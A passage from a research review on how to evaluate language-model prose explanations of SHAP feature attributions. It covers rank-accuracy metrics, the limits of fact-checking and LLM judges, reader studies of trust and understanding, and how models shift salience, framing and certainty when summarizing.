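| Loan length and savings swap | 0.50 | −0.67 | 98% |
| Savings moves to the front | 0 | 0 | 38% |

Swapping credit history and savings, which are nearly tied, lowers rank accuracy as much as swapping savings and loan length. Kendall's tau separates those two cases but doesn't distinguish a harmless swap of neighbours from a serious one. The last column adds up the differences in weight between all pairs of items and gives the share of that total that comes from pairs in the wrong order. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest adding weights to their scores but don't specify how, and this is one simple way.

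In the bottom row, moving a single item to the front pushes all the others down by one, so every rank is wrong and rank accuracy falls to zero, even though loan length, account balance and credit history are still in the right order relative to each other. An omission can also shift ranks. If B had put its three items in the correct order, the rank of savings would still have counted as an error because it would have come third instead of fourth.

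The extracted rank also mostly reflects the order in which the text mentions the items. He and Martens note that it normally follows this order, except when the wording contradicts it, as when "most critically" introduced the least important factor. They found this conflict in only 2 of their 100 starting narratives. Order is a reasonable proxy as long as writers put the main reason first. It fails when a narrative openly orders its reasons another way, such as by what the applicant can change most easily. An extraction model that relies on position would then record rank errors even though the text is accurate.

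Items that the narrative leaves out don't directly affect the accuracies. A letter that said only "The loan is long, which raised the risk" would score 1 for rank and sign while covering a quarter of the items. Studies differ on how to score missing values. If a narrative describes three of its four values loosely and gets the fourth wrong, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues would leave out the three loose descriptions and give it a value accuracy of 0. He and Martens count a missing value as correct, so they would give it 0.75. Invented inputs can also go unpenalized, because the original method drops any extracted input that isn't in the dataset. A sentence about the applicant losing their job would not lower any of the three scores.

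The separate record that Van den Bulck and colleagues keep of omitted inputs makes up for some of this. Coverage of the top three was close to complete for the larger models. The smallest, Ministral 14B, mentioned 94% of them on average. The researchers also score tone, using a list of 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative English words:

$$S = \frac{n_{pos} - n_{neg}}{n_{pos} + n_{neg}}$$

The tone score ranges from −1 to 1 and describes the whole narrative, so it can't show that the worried tone in B applies to savings and not to loan length. The score also depends on the subject's vocabulary. Explanations of refused loans averaged 0.16 and explanations of refused promotions 0.49, apparently because the loan narratives repeat the word "risk" while the promotion narratives mention commitment and stability. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore compare tone only within a dataset. Neither the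 tone score nor the accuracies would show that C describes everything as "major".

### Why fact-checking does not measure emphasis

Most automatic checks of machine-written text measure whether its claims are supported, not whether it keeps the weights. They split the text into short claims, look each one up in a trusted source and report the share that the source supports, called precision. The claims in Narrative B, such as "the savings are small" and "the small savings raised the risk", are all true, so its precision is 100%.

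Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, found that such a score hardly reflects omissions. They collected a language model's answers to 6,733 questions and had it delete the most important piece of information from each, changing the rest as little as possible. For example, an answer about which tribe Geronimo belonged to lost the sentence that named the Apache. The average score on a widely used fact-checking metric moved from 83.62% to 83.58% for open-ended questions and rose slightly, from 82.58% to 82.75%, for questions with a single right answer. The metric counts only the claims that remain in an answer, and deleting one claim leaves the others as true as before.

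Giving important claims more weight does not make precision detect omissions, because a missing claim can't lower the average, however important it would have been. When Wanner and colleagues counted only the claims that a language model had labelled vital to the question, precision still hardly changed (82.69% before the deletion and 82.88% after it, for open-ended questions). Recall, the share of the vital facts that the answer contains, fell from 52% to 27% for single-answer questions. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also pairs precision with a recall score in which important facts count for more.

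Measuring recall requires a list of what the text should have covered, and for most subjects nobody has one. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) gets one from Formula 1 timing data, from which code can derive every checkable fact about a pit stop or an overtaking manoeuvre. A model that states only one fact about a race, and gets it right, has a precision of 1. In the Portuguese part of the test, Grok 4.3 was the most precise of the large commercial and open models, with 89% of its claims supported, but it covered only 46% of the relevant facts. When precision and recall counted equally, it came last and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a precision of 82%, came first. Average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47 when the models were told in English to state every supportable fact.

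Structured evidence is easier to check against than most, because the table already lists the items and their weights, so a language model doesn't have to guess the weights. A check that uses only precision is therefore hard to justify. Recall alone isn't enough either, since C covers everything in the table.

Emphasis is hard to check because a text implies it rather than stating it as a claim. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes a distinction close to Grice's between whether a claim is sound, which depends on its meaning, and whether it misleads, which depends on what readers infer from it. Splitting a text into separate claims can preserve the truth of each one but lose what the whole text implied. For example, splitting B this way loses its suggestion that savings were the main reason. Extracting ranks puts that implied claim in a form that code can check.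 A fact-checker could also add "savings mattered most" to its list of claims, but it would then be measuring emphasis as well as checking facts.

### Grades, similarity and perplexity

A simpler approach is to show another language model the narrative and the evidence and ask it for a grade. Such judges are poor at noticing what is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using clinical notes they had first corrected against transcripts of the consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by a single error and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower, with 0.50 expected from guessing. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. They explain that the question "is anything missing?" gives the judge no piece of text to examine. Doctors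 may not share this weakness. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing drafted messages missed most errors of both kinds but caught omissions about as often as false statements.

Rewording the prompt and taking votes made little difference. Detection improved when the system first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked each one against the note, but the better of two versions still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. Part of the difficulty was compiling the list, which a SHAP table makes unnecessary. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) alters a fact in the source and measures how much the support for a fixed summary changes, without asking a judge. If the change is small, the summary probably didn't depend on that fact.

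General quality ratings measure emphasis even less directly. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate the output of SHAP and other explanation tools from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. The ratings agreed fairly well with people's (a rank correlation of 0.69), so they are a useful guide to how an explanation comes across. But none of the eight qualities concerns the balance between items. A letter that opened with sensible advice about savings could score highly on clarity and actionability even if savings had little effect on the decision.

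Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried two other general measures. One was similarity to a human-written narrative about the same case, calculated by converting both texts to vectors and measuring the angle between them. When they reversed the order of importance and all the signs in the tables given to the synthesis models, similarity fell from around 0.92 by at most about 0.01. The words were nearly the same, and the measure mostly reflects a text's topic.

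The other was perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a piece of text:

$$PPL = \Bigl(\prod_{i=0}^{N-1} p_i\Bigr)^{-1/N}$$

where *p_i* is the probability that the model gave to word *i* (strictly a token, which may be part of a word) after reading the ones before it, and *N* is the number of tokens. They hoped that it would reveal unreasonable assumptions. In isolation it did. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy", and when the researchers rewrote 47 assumptions to make them less reasonable, perplexity went down in only five cases. But when the synthesis models wrote from reversed tables, the perplexity of their assumptions rose for some and fell for others, probably because each model found a plausible-sounding reason for whatever the table contained. He and Martens tried the measure again, got similarly uninformative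 results and dropped it. It would be even less use for emphasis, since an opening sentence about small savings is no more surprising than one about a long loan.

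## What fluent prose does for the reader

Rank accuracy, coverage and perplexity describe the text, but only a study of readers can show whether the narrative helps them more than the table does.

A narrative could help readers in four ways. They may prefer it to other formats. They may understand the prediction better, so that the invented loan applicant could say afterwards that the length of the loan counted most. They may make better decisions, as when a loan officer overrules the credit model when it is wrong. Or they may gain warranted confidence, trusting the model more when it is right than when it is wrong. There is good evidence that people prefer narratives and some evidence that narratives help them understand predictions. The evidence on decisions and confidence is thinner, and much of it is discouraging.

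### Preference

Martens and colleagues showed 66 people without training in data science a set of SHAPstories, which are explanations GPT-4 wrote from SHAP values. They found the story a convincing interpretation of the prediction in 93.2% of cases, and 92.4% agreed that the stories were easy to interpret. They saw the features and the story but not the SHAP values, so they couldn't tell whether a story gave each feature the right weight.

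The 36 data scientists in another survey did see the SHAP values, and they found the stories convincing in 77.8% of cases. Only 38.9% felt more confident in their own understanding with the stories than without them, yet 91.7% thought a general audience would. Five objected that the stories rest on assumptions that may be wrong, and one complaint was that the stories were "postulating beyond the facts". The data scientists differed from the public both in training and in what they saw, so we can't tell which made them more critical.

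Readers can also prefer a text that is less accurate. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues had nine experts and eleven laypeople compare a template's answer with a language model's answer to the same question about a credit or diabetes prediction. On a scale from 1 to 5, laypeople rated the language model's answers 3.94 for usefulness and the templates' answers 2.49, and the experts' ratings were similar (4.19 and 2.94). But when the answers concerned SHAP values, the experts rated the language model only 2.35 for factual correctness, against 4.55 for the template. The designers had flipped the axis of the SHAP chart to make it easier for laypeople, and the language model sometimes used the standard interpretation despite its instructions. Laypeople still preferred its answers. The study included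 only five SHAP answers. The templates were also rather technical, so a better-written template might have done well too.

Some of the high ratings in this field come from language models rather than people. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, built a system that predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital and explains the prediction. Its narratives scored 0.81 on "human-aligned" criteria, against 0.56 for SHAP output in plain text. However, a language model, gpt-oss:20b, gave the scores, and no clinician took part. "Human-aligned" describes only the criteria. The narratives scored much higher on usefulness (0.82 against 0.50) and on helping a reader make sense of the case (0.79 against 0.27), but about the same on faithfulness (0.76 against 0.75).

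The NEURON narratives also covered 94% of the SHAP weight, counting only features above a minimum size. That is a good result, but code had already written out the main features and their effects before the language model received them. The narratives got the name, value and direction all correct for only 72% of the items. All 30 narratives came from the same patient data, so these figures are weak evidence of how the system would do with other patients.

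Lukassen and colleagues studied 660 explanations of electricity forecasts, again graded by language models, and found that the model that wrote an explanation affected its grade far more than the evidence did. DeepSeek-R1's texts averaged 4.66 out of 5, GPT-4o's 4.29 and those of the much smaller Llama-3-8B 3.90. The choice of model accounted for about half of the variation in scores for usefulness to experts, and the presence or absence of attributions for 2%. Such grades seem to measure mostly how well a model writes. The researchers point out that they measured the quality of the explanations, not their utility.

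### Understanding

Martens and colleagues also tested comprehension with 68 people acting as bank employees. Each person answered four questions twice, once with a SHAPstory and once with a SHAP plot, about different applicants. The table gives the share of correct answers for the first three questions. The fourth has no correct answer, so the table gives the share of people who made the same decision as the credit model.

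| Question | SHAPstory | SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best describes why the applicant got this assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would a change in two features probably affect the model's decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Which credit decision would you make? | 44.1% | 44.1% |

This is good evidence that prose helps people who can't read a SHAP plot. The differences on the first two questions are too large to be due to chance, but the difference on the third is not. The 50-point gain on the first question probably overstates the benefit of the stories, because GPT-4 was prompted to end each one with a summary and readers had to give a summary to answer the question. The second question is a fairer test, and the gain there was 16 points. None of the questions directly tested whether readers understood the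 relative weights of the factors, so readers could have answered well and still misjudged them.

People are not very good at judging how much an explanation has helped them. In the same survey, 72.1% favoured the stories for speed, but they took 10.6% longer to answer with a story than with a plot.

A large randomised experiment in *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention* shows that a feeling of insight can increase a lot while little else changes. Leng, Liu and Ruiz asked 1,363 people to think of their closest friend and imagine that this friend had enjoyed two restaurants. Participants then saw a recommendation for a third restaurant, with one of four explanations or none, and rated it on the friend's behalf from 1 to 7.

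| Explanation | My friend has gained insight into why | The restaurant matches my friend's interests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 4.77 |
| Similar to restaurants the friend likes | 4.91 | 5.47 |
| Popular with people of similar taste | 5.12 | 5.48 |
| Prose based on SHAP values | 5.45 | 4.83 |
| Prose based on the recommender's own internal weights | 5.71 | 5.82 |

The SHAP prose raised people's feeling of insight by more than two points but hardly changed whether they thought the restaurant suited their friend. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because an explanation that reveals weak reasons shouldn't make a recommendation more attractive.

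The success of the last explanation is harder to interpret. In one scenario, participants first read that the friend's two favourites had chicken wings, bike parking and a casual atmosphere, and suited both lunch and dinner. The explanation based on internal weights repeated all of these points. The SHAP version repeated only the casual atmosphere and added free WiFi, kid-friendly options and a lively bar. Participants may have rated the weights-based explanation more highly because it repeated what they had just read. The experiment doesn't show which explanation gave them a more accurate idea of how the recommender worked.

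### Decisions

Better understanding did not make the bank employees in Martens and colleagues' survey agree more with the credit model's decisions, but the survey didn't record whether the employees' own decisions were right. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) measured whether people decided correctly in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a study with 320 participants. Each participant saw a table of facts about a person and decided whether that person earned above a threshold or, in the other half of the experiment, whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three of the four groups also read a narrative that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

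None of the narratives measurably changed accuracy. GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions without feature attributions to work from, so the result concerns fluent reasons in general rather than narratives based on SHAP values. But it agrees with earlier work on explanations without prose. Marusich and colleagues note that showing people which features mattered typically doesn't improve their decisions. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified cases more accurately when they saw similar past cases, but not when they saw highlighted features. A narrative based on SHAP values, however well written, may therefore fail to improve decisions because they require different evidence.

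Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested narratives that did come from SHAP values. They returned to the electricity forecasts, chose a set-up that had produced highly rated explanations, and collected 2,730 judgments on five tasks. The judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the same language models that had written the narratives. They always had the raw data, the forecast and the SHAP values. The table shows their accuracy with and without a narrative.

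| Task | Without narrative | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Say how far off the forecast was (four categories) | 0.417 | 0.392 |
| 2. The same task, with an extra control | 0.450 | 0.479 |
| 3. Predict how the forecast changes when the main inputs change | 0.533 | 0.579 |
| 4. Do the first task after studying five earlier weeks, with or without their narratives | 0.364 | 0.405 |
| 5. Say whether a forecast is reliable: normal data | 0.950 | 0.983 |
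| 5. Say whether a forecast is reliable: distorted data | 0.300 | 0.150 |

The narratives did not reliably improve accuracy on any task. On the first four tasks the differences were small and could all be due to chance, though three favoured the narratives. Without a narrative, the judges had the same information in the first two tasks, yet they scored 0.417 on the first and 0.450 on the second, so the fall from 0.417 to 0.392 when the first task included a narrative means very little.

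These null results are weaker evidence against narratives than they look, because the first task may have been nearly impossible. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 fell in the second category (an error between 5% and 15%), so a judge who always chose that category would have scored 0.483. Neither judge had enough information to beat that score on average, with or without a narrative.

Language models also differ from the readers they stand in for. GPT-4o can read a table of SHAP values, and a narrative that restates the table gives it nothing new. The people in Martens and colleagues' survey did badly with SHAP plots, so they had much more to gain. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* also used language models in place of people, and on one of its two tasks the models did so well without advice that an explanation could barely improve their results. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that human readers might do even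 worse with narratives than the models did, because fluent text sways people more easily. That is possible, but testing it would require a study with people.

### Confidence

Marusich and colleagues' narratives had no effect on accuracy, but people who read them followed GPT-4o's prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive narratives made people slower and less able to tell a correct prediction from an incorrect one.

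In their second task, Lukassen and colleagues tried to find out whether this kind of confidence comes from a narrative's content or whether any fluent text would have the same effect. They used a placebo, an idea from psychology experiments in which people receive reasons that contain no real information. The placebo was a narrative for a different week, which was just as fluent but had no bearing on the forecast. Participants made some judgments with the correct narrative, some with the placebo, and some with no narrative.

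On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges reported an average confidence of 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. These results don't fully support Lukassen and colleagues' conclusion that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever its content. The increase with the wrong narrative was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and failing to find a difference between 3.95 and 3.90 doesn't prove that there is none. The effect is also small. In the first task, adding a narrative to the full set of structured data produced no reliable increase.

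The result of the fifth task is more worrying. Lukassen and colleagues altered the past consumption figures to be too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones, then ran the forecasting model and SHAP again on the false data. The new SHAP values correctly described how the model had reached its forecast, but the forecast was no longer a good guide to the household's real consumption. The judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one.

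The narratives made the judges more likely to call any forecast reliable. The share rose from 95% to 98% for normal data, where that was correct, and from 70% to 85% for distorted data, where it was wrong. The narratives were faithful to the evidence in that they described the misleading SHAP values as if they made sense, so they could have passed a check of ranks, signs and values. A writer with general knowledge might have remarked that consumption was suspiciously low for the heating season, but these narratives didn't help the judges notice. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are now well behind the best models, and a stronger model might do better.

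Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who also couldn't check the answer for themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. Those who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the correct answers and about 53% of the wrong ones. An explanation arguing for the answer raised these figures to 75% and about 58%. The explanations therefore helped people judge slightly better overall, but mostly made them more likely to accept an answer. With only 25 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain.

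### What smooth prose leaves out

A good narrative can explain what findings mean and how they relate, which a table of SHAP values does not. NEURON gives the language model published thresholds for the clinical measurements, so it can explain that a patient's blood oxygen is dangerously low instead of just reporting a percentage. The sample summary also links high blood urea and low urine output to heart and kidney problems, which a doctor would want to consider together. That link comes from medical knowledge rather than SHAP, but it is useful as long as readers know this. Converting scores into familiar units, such as dollars, also makes an explanation easier to understand.

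But the same summary describes several factors that together raise the patient's risk of death without indicating how much each one contributed, and it doesn't mention anything that lowered the risk. The prompt had ruled out any mention of SHAP or coefficients. Another part of the explanation lists the main features, but a doctor in a hurry may read only the summary.

Raw numbers are tiring to read, but they contain cues about the strength of the evidence. A reader of +0.24, +0.07, −0.06 and +0.05 can see that one factor dominates, the others are small and nearly tied, and one of them points the other way. Prose can keep these cues, as narrative A does with "a little" and "slightly". Fluent writing tends to lose them, because a close call is awkward to put in a sentence and a conflict interrupts the story. "The low balance outweighed the clean repayment record" is true and easy to read, but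 it would be just as true if the record had counted for −0.01 instead of −0.06, and the reader can't tell which it was.

None of these experiments compared SHAP narratives that keep such cues with narratives that lose them. The closest evidence comes from another group in Palod and colleagues' experiment, who read arguments both for and against each answer. They accepted 68% of the correct answers and about 47% of the wrong ones, which was more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones than the answer-only group accepted. Showing the model's full reasoning led to the same overall accuracy, about 60%, so presenting both sides isn't the only thing that can help. But the group that read both sides had the lowest share of wrong answers among those they accepted, at 41%, compared with 44% for the group that read a one-sided explanation.

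Visible conflict seems to help in ordinary question answering too. *PaperTrail* (2026), a paper on an interface that links an AI system's claims to their sources, cites a study in which explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources that people could check reduced their reliance on the incorrect ones. Palod and colleagues report that inconsistencies in the text had the same effect in that study. An editor would normally remove such inconsistencies, but here they gave readers a reason to be careful.

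This creates a problem for anyone who improves narratives by asking readers or language models to rate them. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that optimising explanations for fluency, structure and accessible language may also make them more persuasive, whether or not the prediction is sound. Current grading schemes do little to prevent this. Explingo's, for instance, rewards a narrative for being fluent and concise but gives it no credit for mentioning that two factors were almost tied.

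## What a language model treats as important by default

A language model's default salience is its tendency to keep some kinds of information and drop others when it shortens a text without instructions about how much each part matters. This tendency may affect a narrative written from a SHAP table, even though the table gives the importance of each item, because the synthesis model still has to choose what to leave out and which words to use. Nearly all the evidence on default salience comes from summaries of ordinary text.

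### What survives in ten words

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to measure what a language model treats as important by default. The researchers had 13 models summarize the same documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words, on the assumption that a model drops the least important information first. The documents were abstracts of clinical trials, sections of papers on astrophysics and language technology, and meeting transcripts.

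To compare documents with different contents, the researchers drew up questions that most documents of one type answer, such as which treatment a trial tested. One language model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into single claims. Another then checked which of those claims the summary supported. The answerability of question *t* from summary *s* is

$$f(t,s) = \frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{a \in A_t} e(a,s)$$

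where *A_t* is the set of claims in the full answer and *e* is 1 if the summary supports claim *a* and 0 if it doesn't. A summary that supports one of four claims scores 0.25. The longer a question stays answerable as the summaries shrink, the more salient its topic.

For clinical trials, the study's focus and the condition it treated scored well even in ten-word summaries. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. How often the abstracts covered a topic didn't explain its place in this order. For example, only 26% of the abstracts covered adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts kept them fairly consistently.

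A model that summarized the same trial abstract five times chose largely the same claims each time (agreement was about 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Priorities were also broadly similar across models, and models from the same family did not reliably agree more than models from different families. This agreement on individual claims is better evidence of consistency than the average scores for each question. Those averages had a correlation of 0.98 between runs, but summaries made by selecting text at random reached 0.92, because averaging over many documents makes almost any method look consistent.

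The models' own ratings did not reliably reflect these priorities. The models rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5, but these ratings had an average correlation of only 0.33 with what the models kept in their summaries. The highest correlation was 0.56, for GPT-4o-mini. Asking a synthesis model to rate importance is therefore a poor way to predict what it will emphasize.

The summaries also matched human judgments only weakly. Eighteen experts rated the same questions, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.24 with the models' choices, hardly better than the 0.22 for random selection. The experts often disagreed with each other too, especially about astrophysics (0.16), so no model could have matched them all. Rating a topic is also different from deciding what to put in a summary. Still, all three physicians gave statistical results the top score of 5, while the models'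 summaries gave them the equivalent of 2.5. This disagreement is relevant to explanations because statistical results show how strong a finding is, much as the weights in a SHAP table show how much each input counted.

The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may have different priorities.

### Changes of frame and tone

Framing in Entman's sense covers both what a text omits and how it words what it keeps. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, looked for both in 15,499 summaries of BBC news articles from 27 summarization systems. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the story through a recognizable interpretation, for example by using evaluative words, assigning blame or leaving things out selectively. One human-written summary reports that a study found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A system's version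 left out which animals were found and added alarm, saying that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals".

Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert labelled 320 of the summaries by hand, consulting a second expert when unsure, and agreed with the vote reasonably well (Cohen's kappa of 0.616, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The expert labels confirmed 77.8% of the "framed" votes but also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had voted "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi used these two figures to correct the framing rate for a set of summaries *S*:

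$$FR(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} w_s$$

where *w_s* is 0.778 for a summary voted framed and 0.163 for any other. No system can score below 16.3% or above 77.8%, so the method probably understates the differences between systems.

Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often had higher framing rates than the human writers, who framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of those on health and science. Small models often framed less than people did, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. Models trained further on this kind of summary also framed less, so shortening a text doesn't inevitably lead to framing. The labels describe only the summary, so one that called an event a scandal would count as framed even if the original article had used the same word.

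Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, compared each summary with its source, but only for sentiment. The sources were 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and any difference between the two labels counted as a framing change.

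| Summarizing model | Framing changes, reviews | Framing changes, interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

Most of these changes were mild. The most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral, which accounted for 21.2 of Phi-3-mini's 34.5 percentage points. Reversals between positive and negative occurred in at most 4% of summaries. Some of the changes may not be errors. For example, one reviewer liked a tablet's price and apps but returned it because it had too little storage. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and its summary negative, but a negative summary seems fair because the buyer returned the tablet. All four models are small or old.

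### Broader and firmer than the sources

Summaries can also extend a finding beyond the people or conditions that researchers studied. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It looked for three changes: turning a result about particular participants into a claim about a whole category, changing a result from the past to the present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation. In one trial, dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

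For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 models and DeepSeek as in summaries by human experts. Claude models' summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals. Instructing models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Some changes, such as a switch to the present tense, can be harmless, so these figures measure a tendency to broaden claims rather than a rate of serious error.

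When a model has several sources, it can also make the evidence look more settled than it is. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. Their system extracts the main conclusions from a research report. One language-model agent searches the cited documents for support, another searches for exceptions and contradictions, and a judge model then scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. On one set of questions, 29% of GPT-5.6 Luna's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. The true shares may be lower, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

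One common form of smoothing combines results that nobody has tested together. For example, one report took three techniques that each reduce a model's running costs and concluded that using them together would keep a huge model fast. Part of the problem was that the agents opened few of the documents they cited (19% for Luna and 2% for Claude Sonnet 5). Giving the agents the full documents and telling them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence cut the share of smoothed conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either change alone had a much smaller effect.

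Models also tend to avoid concluding that the evidence is unclear. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 284 findings from medical reviews and asked whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect". DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every individual study pointed to the reviewers' answer and 41% when none did. However, DeepSeek V3 also judged which answer each study pointed to, so misreading the studies could have lowered both their measured agreement with the reviewers and the model's accuracy.

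Asking a model for balance may not help much. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 contentious questions, with source passages on both sides. In GPT-5.4 Mini's answers, 51% of the claims were supported by some passages and contradicted by others, and two prompts asking for balance lowered this only to 50%. A claim that acknowledged both sides would normally have counted as supported by all the passages, so the models could have scored much better.

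### Where an item stands in the input

The order of the input can affect a summary too. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against, with each set presented in all six orders. The prompt asked for a neutral overview that represented every side fairly. The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, regardless of its stance. The effect was modest. Position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity, and measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no reliable difference.

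Alessa and colleagues split each source into thirds and counted a summary as favouring the beginning if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. Between 4.0% and 7.6% of summaries met this condition. This isn't clear evidence that position itself matters, because people often put their main point first and the basic comparison didn't change the order of the text. Asking a model for balance can make the imbalance worse. When they told Llama-3-8B to be unbiased and not to omit any part of a review, the share of summaries that favoured the beginning rose from 7.0% to 22.9%.

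Position matters less for newer models, at least when they only have to find an answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. In English, accuracy varied with position by 6.8 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and by 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. *SKA-Bench* (2025) reports a similar pattern for tables and knowledge graphs, where models used relevant entries best at the start or end, but order made little difference to the strongest models. However, a model can find an item in any position and still give the first item too much prominence in its prose.

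### From running text to tables

None of these studies gave the model a number for the importance of each item. The closest test with structured evidence is *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026). They wrote four fixed summaries of statistical results: a clear effect, an apparent effect with another explanation, a reliable finding of no effect, and a study too small to settle the question. A language model reported on each summary 30 times under each of four requests. A second model, which had the correct interpretation, judged whether each report's conclusion was wrong and whether its tone or emphasis was more positive or negative than the results justified. The table gives the range across the four sets of results.

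| Request | Wrong conclusion | Shifted tone |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the results neutrally | 0–3% | 0–7% |
| Be completely honest | 0–13% | 0–10% |
| Make the strongest positive case | 0–100% | 13–97% |
| Look only for faults | 0–97% | 83–100% |

With a neutral request, the model rarely added a slant of its own. This suggests that the framing rates for news and reviews may be too high for structured evidence. But each set of results was a single example repeated many times, and the judge assessed the report as a whole. The model could have described the overall result fairly while giving one number too much prominence.

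The sensitivity to the request does apply here, since Balani and Panda observed it with fixed numbers. Asking why a bank refused a loan is much milder than ordering a model to look only for faults, but the request is still one-sided and may lead the synthesis model to play down a clean repayment record. Broad claims probably occur here too, because a weight doesn't limit how widely a sentence applies. The synthesis model could turn the +0.24 for loan length, which concerns one applicant and one credit model, into the general claim that "long loans are risky".

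The other effects may be weaker with tables. Counterevidence marked with a minus sign is easier to see than a qualification deep in a document. The synthesis model also has the whole table in its prompt, unlike a research agent that cites pages it never opened. If code sorts the table by weight, a tendency to favour the first item gives extra prominence to the item that deserves it most, but the same tendency would do harm in an unsorted table.

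Default salience may pull a narrative away from the weights the model is given, but this is still only a hypothesis. In He and Martens' study, about 90% of the ranks were correct before any revision, so the given weights clearly have a strong influence. The remaining errors could come from default salience, but also from row order, attempts to improve the flow, or mistakes by the extraction model.

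An experiment could separate these causes by changing the weights while keeping the inputs the same. For the invented applicant, there are six ways to assign the contributions +0.24, +0.07 and +0.05 to loan length, account balance and savings. The total stays the same each time, so the prediction and the refusal don't change, and credit history can keep its −0.06. The experimenter would also shuffle the rows, as *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) does for questions whose answers don't depend on row order. Half of the prompts would show the contributions and half would give only their directions. People who hadn't seen the table would then read each narrative and divide 100 points among the inputs according to how much each seemed to matter. A simple model of the result is

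$$e_i = \alpha w_i + \beta p_i + \gamma_i$$

where *e_i* is input *i*'s share of the points, *w_i* its share of the weight, *p_i* its row in the table, and *γ_i* the emphasis it receives regardless of weight and row. With the weights hidden, differences between the *γ* values would show the synthesis model's defaults. If those differences disappeared when the weights were visible, default salience would not have transferred. If they persisted, it would have, at least in part.

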